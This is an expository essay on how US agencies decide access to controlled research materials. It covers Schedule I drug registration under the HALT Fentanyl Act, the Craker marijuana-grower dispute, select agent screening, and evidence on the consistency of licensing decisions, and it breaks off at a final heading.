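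The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, was meant mainly to put fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I permanently, but it also changed the rules for research on every Schedule I drug. A study qualifies for a faster procedure if it has an active investigational new drug application, or if HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds it. The researcher sends the DEA a notice naming the drug and the quantity and showing that the study qualifies and is allowed under state law.

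Under Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), a researcher already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, the DEA must either grant a registration or issue an order to show cause within 45 days of receiving a complete notice.

The 30-day provision is a bigger change than the deadlines in the 2022 law. It lets a registered researcher who has sent a HALT notice begin even if the DEA does not respond, whereas a marijuana applicant must keep waiting. Congress replaced a case-by-case judgment with an eligibility rule, on the reasonable assumption that the FDA or a federal funder had already examined the science. A privately funded experiment on rats has neither a federal grant nor an investigational new drug application, so it would usually still need the older review, and the DEA may examine it more closely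 than a trial in people.

The Act also made several smaller changes:

- Colleagues at the same institution can work under one researcher's registration if the DEA doesn't object within 30 days.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county, if the same institution controls them all.
- A registered researcher who adds a second drug from the same or a less restricted schedule doesn't need a new inspection first.
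- If the government moves a drug into Schedule I during a study, a researcher who already has a Schedule I registration can continue after applying within 90 days.

Congress told the Attorney General to issue rules within six months, by January 16, 2026, but the Justice Department missed the deadline. In February there was still no guidance on basic matters such as where to send a notice, according to BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026). In July the advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that researchers were still waiting. The DEA's list of rules and notices from July through December 4 doesn't include the rules Congress required.

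The HALT Fentanyl Act took effect immediately, so a registered researcher's right to start work 30 days after sending a notice doesn't appear to depend on the Attorney General's guidelines. SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026) describes a scientist who sent a notice and also filed an ordinary application in case the notice failed. Nobody replied to the notice, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law. This is one anonymous account from a group that campaigns against drug prohibition, but the scientist's caution makes sense because someone who misreads the law could lose a registration or face prosecution.

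Researchers may also have trouble getting the drug. For drugs newly added to Schedule I, a copy of the researcher's application is enough under the Act to show a manufacturer or distributor that the sale is legal. The Act has no such provision for researchers who start after sending a notice. A careful supplier might refuse to ship to them, because their only evidence of permission is that the DEA hasn't responded to the notice.

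### Marijuana and psychedelics in 2026

On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical license, to Schedule III, but left recreational marijuana in Schedule I even where state law allows it. Opponents have challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026).

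The department also proposed moving the rest of the plant to Schedule III, and a DEA administrative law judge began hearing evidence on June 29. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs by early November and were waiting for the judge's recommendation. The DEA had not listed a final rule by December 4.

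Rescheduling marijuana may help scientists less than they expect. The 2022 law applies to marijuana by name, whatever schedule it is in. Dorothy Kafka, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in 2024 that the law's registration requirements would remain until Congress changed them. Representative Earl Blumenauer, a sponsor of the law, called this a "nonbinding interpretation" and said he was confident that marijuana would receive every benefit of rescheduling. Kafka's reading fits the text better, though Blumenauer's view is good evidence of what the sponsors wanted.

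In April 2026 President Trump signed an executive order expanding the review of psychedelic drugs, and the FDA then planned very fast reviews for three of them, according to OPB's *FDA plans ultra-fast review of three psychedelic drugs following Trump directive* (2026). Nearly all psychedelics were still in Schedule I, so the order didn't remove the need for a DEA registration. In September the DEA proposed adding five more psychedelics, all chemical relatives of psilocybin, to Schedule I.

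The DEA also limits how much of each Schedule I drug manufacturers can make in a year. It raised the limit for psilocybin from 30,000 grams in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026, citing research needs, according to Highly Capitalized's *DEA Increases Psychedelics Production Quotas for 2026*. Even a researcher with an excellent protocol and a valid registration can therefore depend on the DEA's decisions about manufacturers. Marijuana researchers depended on such decisions for half a century.

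### One farm for the whole country

From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only authorized source of marijuana for research in the United States (Green Rush News, 2026). It grew the plants under a federal contract, which the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) later took over, and the government supplied them to approved studies. A scientist who wanted a different strain or a stronger product couldn't legally order it from another American grower. After the DEA approved more growers, R Street argued that they still didn't produce the variety of products people used, which made it harder to apply study results outside the laboratory.

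In June 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to become a second grower. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, a nonprofit that wanted to develop marijuana into a prescription medicine, would pay for the project. The association wanted to avoid NIDA because privately funded studies that used the Mississippi marijuana then needed approval from a separate Public Health Service committee, even if the FDA had already allowed them. HHS abolished that review in 2015.

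Craker wanted to manufacture a Schedule I drug in bulk, which falls under a different part of the Act from a researcher's registration. A bulk manufacturer's registration must be consistent with the public interest and with American treaty obligations. The public interest factors include control of diversion, compliance with state and local law, past convictions, experience, and anything else relevant to public health and safety. Under the Act, controlling diversion includes limiting the number of manufacturers to those that can provide an "adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions."

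In December 2004, after Craker had gone to court over the delay, the DEA began proceedings to deny the application. Administrative law judge Mary Ellen Bittner heard the case in 2005 and recommended in February 2007 that the DEA register him. She found that the risk of diversion was minimal, that researchers' supply and competition were both inadequate, and that a second grower would not violate the treaty.

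Michele Leonhart, then the DEA's acting head, rejected the recommendation in January 2009. She concluded that Mississippi's supply was adequate and that there was enough competition, because other growers could bid for the government contract when it came up for renewal. The DEA reconsidered the case at Craker's request and confirmed the refusal in 2011.

The federal appeals court in Boston upheld that decision in *Craker v. DEA* (2013). The judges found that the DEA's interpretation of the Act was permissible and that the evidence supported its findings. They did not have to decide whether a second grower would be good for research. Craker had spent almost 12 years on the application, which the judge who heard the witnesses thought the DEA should grant.

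The DEA's arguments were better than this history might suggest. Each additional farm is another place where workers or burglars can steal marijuana, which has a large illegal market, and Congress had told the agency to consider the number of manufacturers. Approving a second grower would also have made it hard to justify refusing a third or a tenth. Bittner's finding that Craker's project was low-risk did not fully answer this concern, because the DEA was considering a policy for all future growers as well as one application.

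The treaty argument also had merit. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires a country that allows marijuana cultivation to license the growers and have a government agency buy and take possession of the crop. Under the Mississippi contract, the government controlled the harvest. Craker planned to grow marijuana for a private organization, so his plan would have needed a different arrangement.

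But the treaty doesn't limit a country to one farm. In August 2016 the DEA invited other growers to apply, saying that interest in marijuana research had increased and that the treaty allowed it to register more growers. More than 30 applied, but the DEA approved none of them for years. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch binding legal advice, concluded that the existing system violated the treaty and that the DEA needed to take control of the crops itself.

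The DEA issued a rule in December 2020 under which it buys each marijuana harvest and takes possession within four months. It began approving new growers in 2021. The DEA had been reluctant partly because this solution required it to trade in marijuana, but it could have proposed a similar arrangement when Craker first applied.

The supply argument was weaker. Studies had to get through a process that the government controlled, and scientists who needed something Mississippi didn't grow may never have applied. Even if every approved study received its marijuana, that didn't show that supply was adequate, and low demand for the only available product was poor evidence that nobody wanted a different one.

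The public interest standard allowed the DEA to refuse Craker without showing that he was dishonest or that his laboratory was unsafe. The agency could weigh the benefit of another grower against the existing supply and decide that the country had enough. It was also able to reverse its policy in 2016 even though Congress had not changed the standard. Both decisions may have been lawful, so an agency's success in court is a poor test of whether it used its discretion well.

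Craker might have a better chance in court today. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute merely because the interpretation is reasonable. Judges would now have to decide for themselves what "adequately competitive conditions" means. But they would still defer to the DEA's findings of fact, and much of the dispute was about whether the existing supply was good enough.

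The standard also lets the DEA approve an applicant with little explanation. In 2026 it registered the Usona Institute, a nonprofit that studies psychedelics, as a bulk manufacturer of Schedule I drugs. The notice, DEA's *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Registration* (2026), gives the agency's conclusion on the statutory factors in one sentence, so a rejected applicant would learn almost nothing from it about how to succeed.

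Existing manufacturers can try to block new applicants. When the Scottsdale Research Institute, which studies marijuana as a treatment, applied in January 2026 to manufacture it in bulk, companies already registered to make the same substances could object or request a hearing, according to PolicyRisk (2026). These companies may know a lot about security, but they also have a financial interest in the decision.

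In 2022, Congress made it harder for the DEA to assume that one supplier is enough by requiring the Attorney General to assess every year whether researchers have an adequate and uninterrupted supply of marijuana, including specific strains.

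## How access to dangerous pathogens is decided

A scientist who wants to handle anthrax bacteria must not fall into any of nine categories that Congress wrote into criminal law, such as people with a serious conviction or unlawful immigration status. She doesn't have to persuade a federal official that she is trustworthy. The outcome is less predictable for her university, because officials judge whether its laboratory is safe and secure enough.

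Congress created both requirements after someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. Earlier federal rules mainly covered shipments of pathogens between laboratories. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, made it a crime for "restricted persons," meaning people in the disqualifying categories, to possess select agents. In 2002 Congress required laboratories to register and made unregistered possession a crime for anyone, according to a congressional committee report.

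The government issued the first detailed regulations in December 2002. Eleven months later it amended them so that laboratories and their staff could get provisional approval while the FBI finished its checks, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005).

### Registering the laboratory

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department regulates those that threaten animals or plants. Anthrax threatens both people and livestock, so a university that wants to work with it can apply to either agency.

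The university's application describes the building, the agents and the planned work, and names everyone who will have access. The university must appoint a Responsible Official, who has the authority to enforce the rules and must ensure annual inspections of every registered space. The agency reviews the application and visits the site. If it approves, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and stated activities.

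*Select Agents and Toxins*, in the eCFR, lets the CDC refuse a laboratory that doesn't meet the requirements, or one whose owner or Responsible Official is a restricted person or a terrorism suspect. The CDC may also refuse if this is "necessary to protect public health and safety," which is nearly as open-ended as the public interest standard the DEA applied to Lyle Craker's marijuana farm. Scientific merit is not among the grounds for refusal, so officials don't assess the university's vaccine project the way the FDA assesses a psilocybin protocol.

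Much of the judgment concerns the laboratory's plans. The security plan must be "sufficient" to prevent theft, and the biosafety plan must be "commensurate with the risk." Other requirements are more precise, such as the rule that staff must escort any unapproved cleaner who might be able to reach an agent. A laboratory can replace some of these measures if officials decide that the alternatives are at least as secure.

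At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, according to the program's annual report. Universities made up 36 percent of them, state and local government laboratories 29 percent, and federal laboratories, including the CDC's own, 13 percent. The 2024 report was the newest on the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page in July 2026.

The program considered 15 applications for new registrations in 2024. It approved seven and refused none. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year, two of them since 2022. As with Schedule I research, the lack of refusals is only weak evidence that registration is easy.

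After it registers, a laboratory still needs officials' approval before it adds a room, an agent or a new line of research. The program approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, and more than half revised the objectives or supporting documents of an existing project.

The program also carried out 196 inspections that year. Inspectors can arrive unannounced and don't always apply the rules consistently. In 2025, laboratories waited an average of 19 business days for the final inspection report, according to a separate Federal Select Agent Program summary.

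If inspectors find serious problems, the agencies can offer the laboratory a voluntary corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who may seek a fine. A laboratory that declines the corrective plan has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. In 2024 one laboratory started a corrective plan, and the program referred one for investigation over its inventory and records but didn't suspend or revoke any registrations.

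### Experiments that need separate approval

Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for experiments that could make an agent much more dangerous:

- making a select agent resistant to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely potent toxin (only botulinum toxin currently meets the threshold)
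- creating hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 by transferring genes that affect how severe the disease is.

The laboratory sends a written request with scientific evidence, and the CDC must answer in writing. The regulation lists no criteria for the decision, so officials have wide discretion. In 2024 the program received two requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

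A scientist can also ask the government to exclude a weakened strain from the regulations on the grounds that it no longer poses a severe threat. The program publishes the exclusions it grants, so other laboratories can rely on them too, whereas an export license is confidential and helps only the company that holds it. In 2024 the Agriculture Department denied a request to exclude a modified African swine fever virus.

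### The FBI check

The university first decides which of its staff have a legitimate need for access, because the 2002 law, reproduced by FindLaw, doesn't allow it to give access to anyone else. Those staff then send the FBI a form and, if they are new, their fingerprints. The FBI's security risk assessment is an electronic search of records, and staff must undergo it again at least every three years.

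The FBI looks mainly for the nine categories in section 175b of the federal criminal code. In the U.S. Code, a restricted person is anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses any controlled drug
- is a foreigner in the United States unlawfully
- has a past commitment to a mental institution or a legal ruling that they are, in the law's old-fashioned wording, a "mental defective"
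- is a citizen of a country that the State Department considers a sponsor of terrorism and lacks US permanent residence, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts for one.

Most of these facts also bar people from having guns under federal law, and none is specific to laboratory work.

Under the CDC's regulations, access "will be denied or revoked" if a person fits one of the categories, and officials have no discretion to make an exception. They may also refuse people whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organization or working for a foreign power, and anyone else if this is necessary to protect public health and safety.

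The Agriculture Department's own statute gives it more latitude. For agents that threaten only animals or plants, it may limit a restricted person's access instead of denying it. The two agencies gave up that flexibility in a joint policy, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Acceptable Conditions for Allowing a “Restricted Person” Access* (2017), which bars restricted persons from access to any select agent. A restricted person may enter a room where a laboratory keeps the agents only if staff have secured the agents and an approved person escorts the visitor throughout.

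Officials can expedite a check for good cause, and the examples in the regulations include a public health emergency and a short visit by "a prominent researcher."

Congress made a drafting error in the criminal law that accompanies the screening. In 2004 it applied the ban on possession to the agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the CDC's regulations. When the final regulations took effect the next year, the agents that threaten only people, including Ebola virus and ricin, were in section 73.3, and section 73.5 contained exemptions. Read literally, the criminal ban didn't cover Ebola virus or ricin until Congress corrected the reference in 2019. The screening could continue because the regulations required it separately.

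### What the refusal rate can show

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. That year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people because they were restricted persons. It had refused between 10 and 30 people each year from 2015 to 2023.

| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
| --- | --- |
| Unlawfully in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
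| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Ruling of "mental defective" | 1 |
| Under indictment | 1 |

The program didn't cite any of the other four categories, including the two that concern terrorism. The most common reason was unlawful presence in the country, but the published figures don't distinguish people who crossed the border illegally from researchers whose visas had lapsed.

The 18 refusals were about 0.4 percent of the 4,228 decisions, or one in 235. The rate for newcomers was probably higher, because the total includes renewals for people who had already passed. For example, if newcomers had received a third of the approvals and all 18 refusals, their refusal rate would have been about 1.3 percent. The total also counts some people more than once, since a scientist can have approval at several institutions.

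The low rate shows that the FBI check rarely stops someone an institution has nominated, so laboratories lose few of the people they choose. But the rate doesn't count people who saw the list and never applied, or whom a university decided not to nominate. It also can't show whether the check works, because the FBI would find few restricted persons either if the list deterred dangerous people from applying or if most dangerous people had clean records.

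### Whom the list bars and whom it misses

Suppose a careful microbiologist smokes marijuana on weekends in a state that allows it. Federal law still lists recreational marijuana in Schedule I, so she is an unlawful user of a controlled substance. If the FBI identifies her as one, the CDC must refuse her access. A colleague who drinks heavily every night but has no criminal record would pass.

The list can also bar a 60-year-old scientist for a nonviolent crime he committed at 19. The law sets no time limit, and the bar is based on the longest sentence the crime could carry, so he is barred even if he never went to prison. An Iranian vaccine researcher on a work visa would also be barred, but she could be approved once she had a green card.

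A technician with a clean record could pass the check while planning to steal a vial, because a records search can't detect intentions. The discretionary grounds for denying access would probably not help unless someone already had reason to suspect him. The FBI concluded that an Army microbiologist with authorized access to anthrax sent the 2001 letters.

The list still has advantages. Applicants can check most of it before they accept a job, and officials can't waive it for a friend. The CDC also avoids making thousands of judgments about people's character, which it would probably not do well. Some of the harsh results come from the rule being so short, as one would expect from Kaplow's argument, and Congress could fix them without giving officials more discretion, for example by disregarding nonviolent convictions after ten years.

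### Appealing a refusal

If the CDC denies a scientist access, she has 180 days to appeal in writing to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and she must give a factual basis for the appeal. If she loses, she can ask a federal court to review the decision.

An appeal helps mainly when the government has its facts wrong, for example if the conviction belongs to someone with the same name or the person's visa was in fact valid. A restricted person gains nothing by proving that she is harmless, because the regulations don't allow exceptions. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded, which may mean only that the FBI's records were accurate.

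Some applicants can become eligible later. For example, an indictment no longer disqualifies an applicant if the case ends in an acquittal, but the statute sets no date after which a conviction or a commitment to a mental institution stops being disqualifying.

A university can also appeal if the CDC refuses or revokes its registration. The decision stays in force during the appeal, so the laboratory can't work with select agents in the meantime.

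### Employers' judgment

Employers must also judge the character of people who handle the most dangerous agents. In 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also called for recommendations on how to ensure that people who handle Tier 1 agents are reliable. The agencies added the tier and its security requirements to the regulations through the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012).

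Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, Ebola virus and smallpox. In 2024, 119 of the 230 institutions were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. The extra requirements for these institutions include at least three security barriers against intruders. Guards or police must also be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold intruders until they come.

The suitability requirements are much looser. The university must assess whether the scientist is suitable before letting her work with live anthrax, and must keep monitoring her afterward. It must also have procedures for staff to report their own or their colleagues' problems that could affect safety or security. But the regulations don't define suitability or list what would make a person unsuitable, so each institution largely sets its own standard.

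The National Select Agent Registry's *Security Risk Assessment FAQ's* (2013) shows how much latitude employers had in vetting people. A laboratory with a visiting trainee could run its own checks of references, employment and criminal history, or accept those made by the trainee's home institution. It could also turn the trainee away if it could not verify those checks.

An employer can notice things a records search would miss, such as threats or heavy drinking. It can also act on gossip or a personal grudge, and some staff may hide an illness because they fear a colleague will report it. Two universities could easily reach different conclusions about the same person.

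The right to appeal covers only the government's decisions, so a scientist can't use it to challenge her employer's finding that she is unsuitable. The 18 refusals published in the annual report also exclude such cases, which probably involve the most discretion.

Smallpox has a further requirement that no other agent has. Anyone with unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret security clearance.

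### Changes since 2024

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. This research includes experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or more harmful. The order mainly affects who can get federal money. As of August 18, 2026, the CDC had not amended its regulations on registration, screening or restricted experiments since the order. It last changed the screening rules in 2017 and the rules on restricted experiments in 2021.

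Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, has moved into Tier 1 since the end of 2024, so laboratories that hold it now have to assess their staff's suitability. On January 16, 2025, a rule in the Federal Register removed three species of *Brucella* from the select agent list, along with a virus that infects horses and a plant pathogen. People usually catch *Brucella* bacteria from livestock or unpasteurized milk, and the three species were the agents that appeared most often on CDC-led registrations in 2024. After the removal, a scientist with a decades-old conviction could work with them without breaking the select agent rules, but still couldn't work with anthrax.

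## Whether like applicants get like answers

An agency is consistent if it gives the same answer, including any conditions attached to an approval, to applications that are alike in every way the legal standard makes relevant. The answer shouldn't depend on which official or office handles the application or, unless the policy has changed, on the year.

Officials can be consistent and still be wrong. If every FDA reviewer distrusted a sound way of testing psilocybin, they would all reject the same good protocols. Consistency also differs from predictability, which depends on what applicants can find out in advance. Officials who all follow the same secret guideline are consistent, but applicants have to guess what it says. If everyone knows that one DEA field office is stricter than another, researchers can predict the answers but still receive unequal treatment.

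### What approval rates hide

Suppose two licensing officers review the same 100 applications and each approves 80. They look equally strict, but they may have approved different applications:

| | Officer B approves | Officer B refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer A approves | 65 | 15 |
| Officer A refuses | 15 | 5 |

The two officers agree on 70 of the 100 applications. For the other 30, the outcome depends on which officer gets the file. Agreement on 70 is only slightly more than chance would produce. Two officers who each approved 80 applications at random would agree on about 68, both approving about 64 and both refusing about 4.

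The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. Here it is (70 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One office may approve fewer applications than another because it receives weaker ones, so different approval rates don't prove inconsistency. A better test is blind re-review, in which several officials decide the same closed files without knowing the original outcome or each other's answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test for export licenses, Schedule I research or select agents.

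### Ten agencies, the same 221 claims

Federal disability benefits provide a benchmark. The United States has one legal definition of disability for these benefits, but state agencies decide who meets it. GAO's *The Social Security Administration Should Provide More Management and Leadership in Determining* (1976) describes how ten of these agencies decided the same 221 claims. Another state had already decided the claims, approving about half, and the files contained all the evidence behind its decisions. Each agency could approve a claim, deny it or ask for more documents.

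All ten agencies gave the same answer on only 48 claims, or 22 percent. Their approval rates ranged from 31 to 47 percent. Four agencies each approved 91 claims, but they denied 90, 75, 54 and 53.

Unanimity among ten reviewers is hard to reach. If each agency had independently departed from the usual answer on 14 percent of claims, all ten would have agreed on only about 22 percent of them. But the actual disagreements were more than occasional slips. On 156 of the claims, most of the agencies felt able to approve or deny, but on 37 of those, fewer than six gave the same answer.

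GAO partly blamed the instructions and training. State officials considered 42 terms in the medical criteria too vague, including "moderate" and "recurrent." One agency received 318 new instructions in a single year, and initial training for examiners lasted from 6 to 24 weeks. But GAO couldn't determine how much these problems mattered, because the decisions also required so much individual judgment.

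The Social Security Administration, which ran the program, also decided the claims. It agreed with only 76 of the 119 decisions that at least six states had supported, and it denied one claim that all ten had approved. Either the ten states or the federal reviewers were wrong about that applicant, and we can't tell which by measuring consistency.

The department responsible for the program had serious reservations about whether the test was valid and representative. The sample wasn't random, so the 22 percent doesn't apply to the 2.5 million claims that agencies processed in 1975. In real cases, an agency that asked for more documents might have received them and then agreed with the others. But missing documents don't explain the 36 claims in which at least one agency found that the applicant couldn't do substantial work and approved the claim, while at least one other found that the applicant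 could and denied it.

Inconsistent decisions on disability claims persisted for decades. In 1997, GAO's *Social Security Disability* reported that judges hearing appeals were far more likely than state agencies to find people unable to work, even given the same evidence in the same case.

### Two departments, the same export applications

The closest thing to this test in export licensing is a comparison of the Commerce and Defense departments in the 1980s. A presidential directive in January 1985 gave Defense a larger role in reviewing exports to 15 countries outside the Soviet bloc. GAO's *Export Licensing* (1986) followed all 671 applications that Defense reviewed under the directive in the first 12 days of April 1985.

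| Defense's recommendation | Commerce approved | Commerce denied | Returned or still pending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve (611) | 482 | 7 | 122 |
| Deny (60) | 39 | 3 | 18 |

Commerce approved or denied 531 of these applications, and its decision matched Defense's recommendation in 91 percent of them. Both departments favored approval so often that random decisions at the same rates would have matched 90.5 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.09, and it barely changes if we count returned applications as refusals. The departments agreed on an outright denial only three times.

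Commerce knew what Defense had recommended, which should have increased agreement if it had any effect. But the departments often had different information, so they weren't judging identical files. In nine cases, Defense had commercial reports that the buyer did much of its business in China, but it told Commerce only that the information about end use was inadequate. Commerce approved four of the nine. Commerce, in turn, didn't share its own list of suspicious buyers with Defense.

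The Defense and Commerce departments also disagreed about policy. Defense objected to 27 of the 60 applications because the buyer planned to resell the goods to customers whom American officials couldn't identify. Commerce's regulations generally allowed resale within the destination country, and it approved 19 of the 27. The two departments were applying different standards, so more careful officials wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

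Defense replied that the issue was the quality of the reviews, not consistency between the departments. GAO answered that departments applying the same policy to the same application should usually agree, and that if they did, it would be reasonable to question whether Defense's review was necessary. So both frequent disagreement and near-perfect agreement would count against Defense's role. I think the best case for a second reviewer is that it may know something the first one doesn't. In 1985 Defense had such information but often withheld it from the department making the decision.

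In 1989, GAO reported that the two departments had agreed on 90 percent of 10,380 licensing actions over about a year. This figure has the same weakness as the 91 percent, and we can't correct it for chance without knowing how many applications each department wanted to deny.

The 1989 audit also examined 66 exports to countries outside the Soviet bloc and China. Commerce had prohibited re-export, resale or transfer as a condition of 43 of them. GAO found that Commerce didn't apply the re-export condition consistently and that Defense didn't consistently consider it necessary. The conditions restated what the regulations already required or what the buyer had promised, so the inconsistency probably did little harm. BIS gave a similar reason when it later deleted conditions without telling Defense.

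### Offices that work from different instructions

Recent evidence mostly concerns the causes of inconsistency and doesn't measure how often similar applicants get different answers. In February 2025, GAO reported on how the State Department reviews applications to export civilian firearms when it advises BIS on them.

Two State Department bureaus coordinate these reviews, and a computer system routes applications to them according to the legal reason for controlling the gun. The nonproliferation bureau handles guns controlled for national security or regional stability, while the economic bureau handles those controlled for crime prevention or under a firearms convention. Many guns fall under several controls, so both bureaus often receive the same application. But the economic bureau has less expertise and can't use the nonproliferation bureau's database of gun distributors, so an application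 that goes only to the economic bureau may get a weaker check. Officials in the two bureaus couldn't explain why the work was divided this way.

The coordinating bureaus can ask other offices for advice, including those responsible for human rights and particular regions. Some of these offices had step-by-step instructions and others had none. An official in one office told GAO that the office would have recommended denial in a couple of cases but didn't know the deadline and answered too late. State went ahead without the advice, and Commerce approved the exports.

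Some applications never reached State. In 2020 its nonproliferation bureau told Commerce not to send certain types of firearms applications for 47 countries. Seven of these countries were on a 2023 State Department list that called for extra human rights review. For example, State had declined to see applications below a certain value for government buyers in Mexico, although the list called for a review of such buyers. None of the reviewing offices that GAO interviewed knew about these instructions.

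GAO didn't compare matched applications, so it couldn't determine how often this disorder changed the outcome. The late recommendations are the most concrete evidence, because an office that knew the deadline would have objected in time. State accepted GAO's recommendation to write department-wide guidance.

Similar exports can also fall under different licensing systems. In 2002, GAO found that Commerce had wrongly classified some items as under its control rather than State's, because it rarely consulted State or Defense. A company whose product was misclassified could have applied to Commerce while a competitor with a similar product applied to State.

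For Schedule I research, the evidence is mainly complaints. The National Institute on Drug Abuse told Congress in 2021 that local DEA field offices interpreted the registration requirements differently, according to Marijuana Moment's *Top Federal Drug Agency Tells Congress About Marijuana Research Barriers Caused By*. The institute said research institutions also interpreted them differently, so some of the surprising answers researchers got may have come from their own universities.

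NIDA's testimony that December, *The Overdose Crisis*, reported that researchers had received inconsistent guidance on whether they could work under a colleague's registration, whether each site on a campus needed its own registration, and whether preparing a drug in its final dosage form required registering as a manufacturer. A psychiatrist who had to register as a manufacturer just to put psilocybin into capsules would face much more work than one who didn't.

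These reports don't count conflicting answers or compare named field offices, and researchers with complaints are more likely to speak up. But the testimony also included an admission that government staff had sometimes wrongly assumed the law required a new inspection when a registered researcher added another drug from the same schedule. Two researchers in the same situation could therefore have faced different requirements because one official had misread the law.

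NIDA also described a "Code H" list of drugs for which the Justice Department applied special procedures or criteria. Researchers didn't always know which drugs were on it or what the extra requirements were. The department may well have applied the list consistently, but researchers couldn't have predicted the result. The Biden administration proposed making the department publish the list. The HALT Fentanyl Act later settled several of the questions about colleagues, sites and inspections.

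For select agents, the best evidence comes from CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a 90-day internal review that the agency's director ordered in the summer of 2015. Some laboratories had reported that inspectors varied in skill and approach. The review doesn't give the number of complaints or compare inspectors, but the CDC took the problem seriously enough to address it in the first recommendation.

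The reviewers wanted inspectors to use measurable checklist items where possible, and to get more specific instructions and training for items that still required judgment. They also proposed a 12-month trial of scoring each problem by severity. This could help because inspectors who find the same fault may still disagree about how much it matters. However, a checklist could lead inspectors to consistently record things that are easy to measure but have little to do with safety.

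### A British standard that changed quietly

A government can be consistent over time and still change its policy. An American company selling rifles to a gun shop in Guatemala could get a license in the summer of 2023. That October, BIS paused new licenses for such sales. In May 2024 it began to presume denial, in July it revoked existing licenses, and in September 2025 it dropped the presumption. BIS wrote the presumption into its public regulations, so exporters could see that the answer depended on the date.

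During the war between Iran and Iraq, the British government adopted guidelines for companies that wanted to sell equipment to either country. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, proposed them in 1984, and they barred the supply of lethal equipment to either side, according to documents quoted in testimony published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. They also limited other military equipment.

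After the ceasefire in August 1988, three junior ministers, from the trade, foreign and defense departments, discussed loosening these limits. *The Guidelines* (1996), the government's own summary of the documents, describes a meeting that December at which they discussed barring only equipment of "direct and significant assistance" to offensive operations in breach of the ceasefire. Officials were soon using this wording on a trial basis. According to a Foreign Office briefing, the new wording was partly meant to let the "public line" catch up with what officials were already doing.

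In February 1989 Iran's leader called for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie. The ministers then agreed to return to a stricter reading of the guidelines for Iran but keep the flexible one for Iraq. They announced neither decision. They drafted an answer for Parliament saying that the government kept the guidelines under constant review and applied them in the light of "prevailing circumstances," including the ceasefire and the peace negotiations. The draft didn't mention the new wording or the different treatment of Iran and Iraq.

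Companies then sold Iraq machine tools that the government had prohibited, according to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*. The affair became a scandal after customs prosecuted executives of one manufacturer, Matrix Churchill, and the trial collapsed in 1992. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) collects the main findings of the inquiry that followed, led by the judge Sir Richard Scott. Scott concluded that the ministers had agreed on a change of policy "in any ordinary use of language" and that the failure to tell Parliament was deliberate. He also found that ministers had licensed sales of lathes to Iraq even though they knew Iraq would make shells with them.

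The government stayed quiet because it worried that an announcement would encourage companies to submit applications that still had no chance, and that Arab states might think Britain was rearming Iran. It insisted that ministers had only interpreted the existing guidelines in new circumstances, and that their answers to Parliament had described the policy accurately. In March 1996, after Scott had reported, it was still telling Parliament that the guidelines hadn't changed (Hansard, 1996).

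Treating Iran and Iraq differently wasn't necessarily inconsistent, since only Iran had threatened Rushdie. The secrecy is much harder to defend. A company that believed the published policy might not have applied to sell to Iraq, while a competitor with better contacts could have learned that officials had relaxed their approach. Ministers could have avoided the hopeless applications they feared by publishing the new wording with examples of what it still prohibited.

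### Are any two cases really alike?

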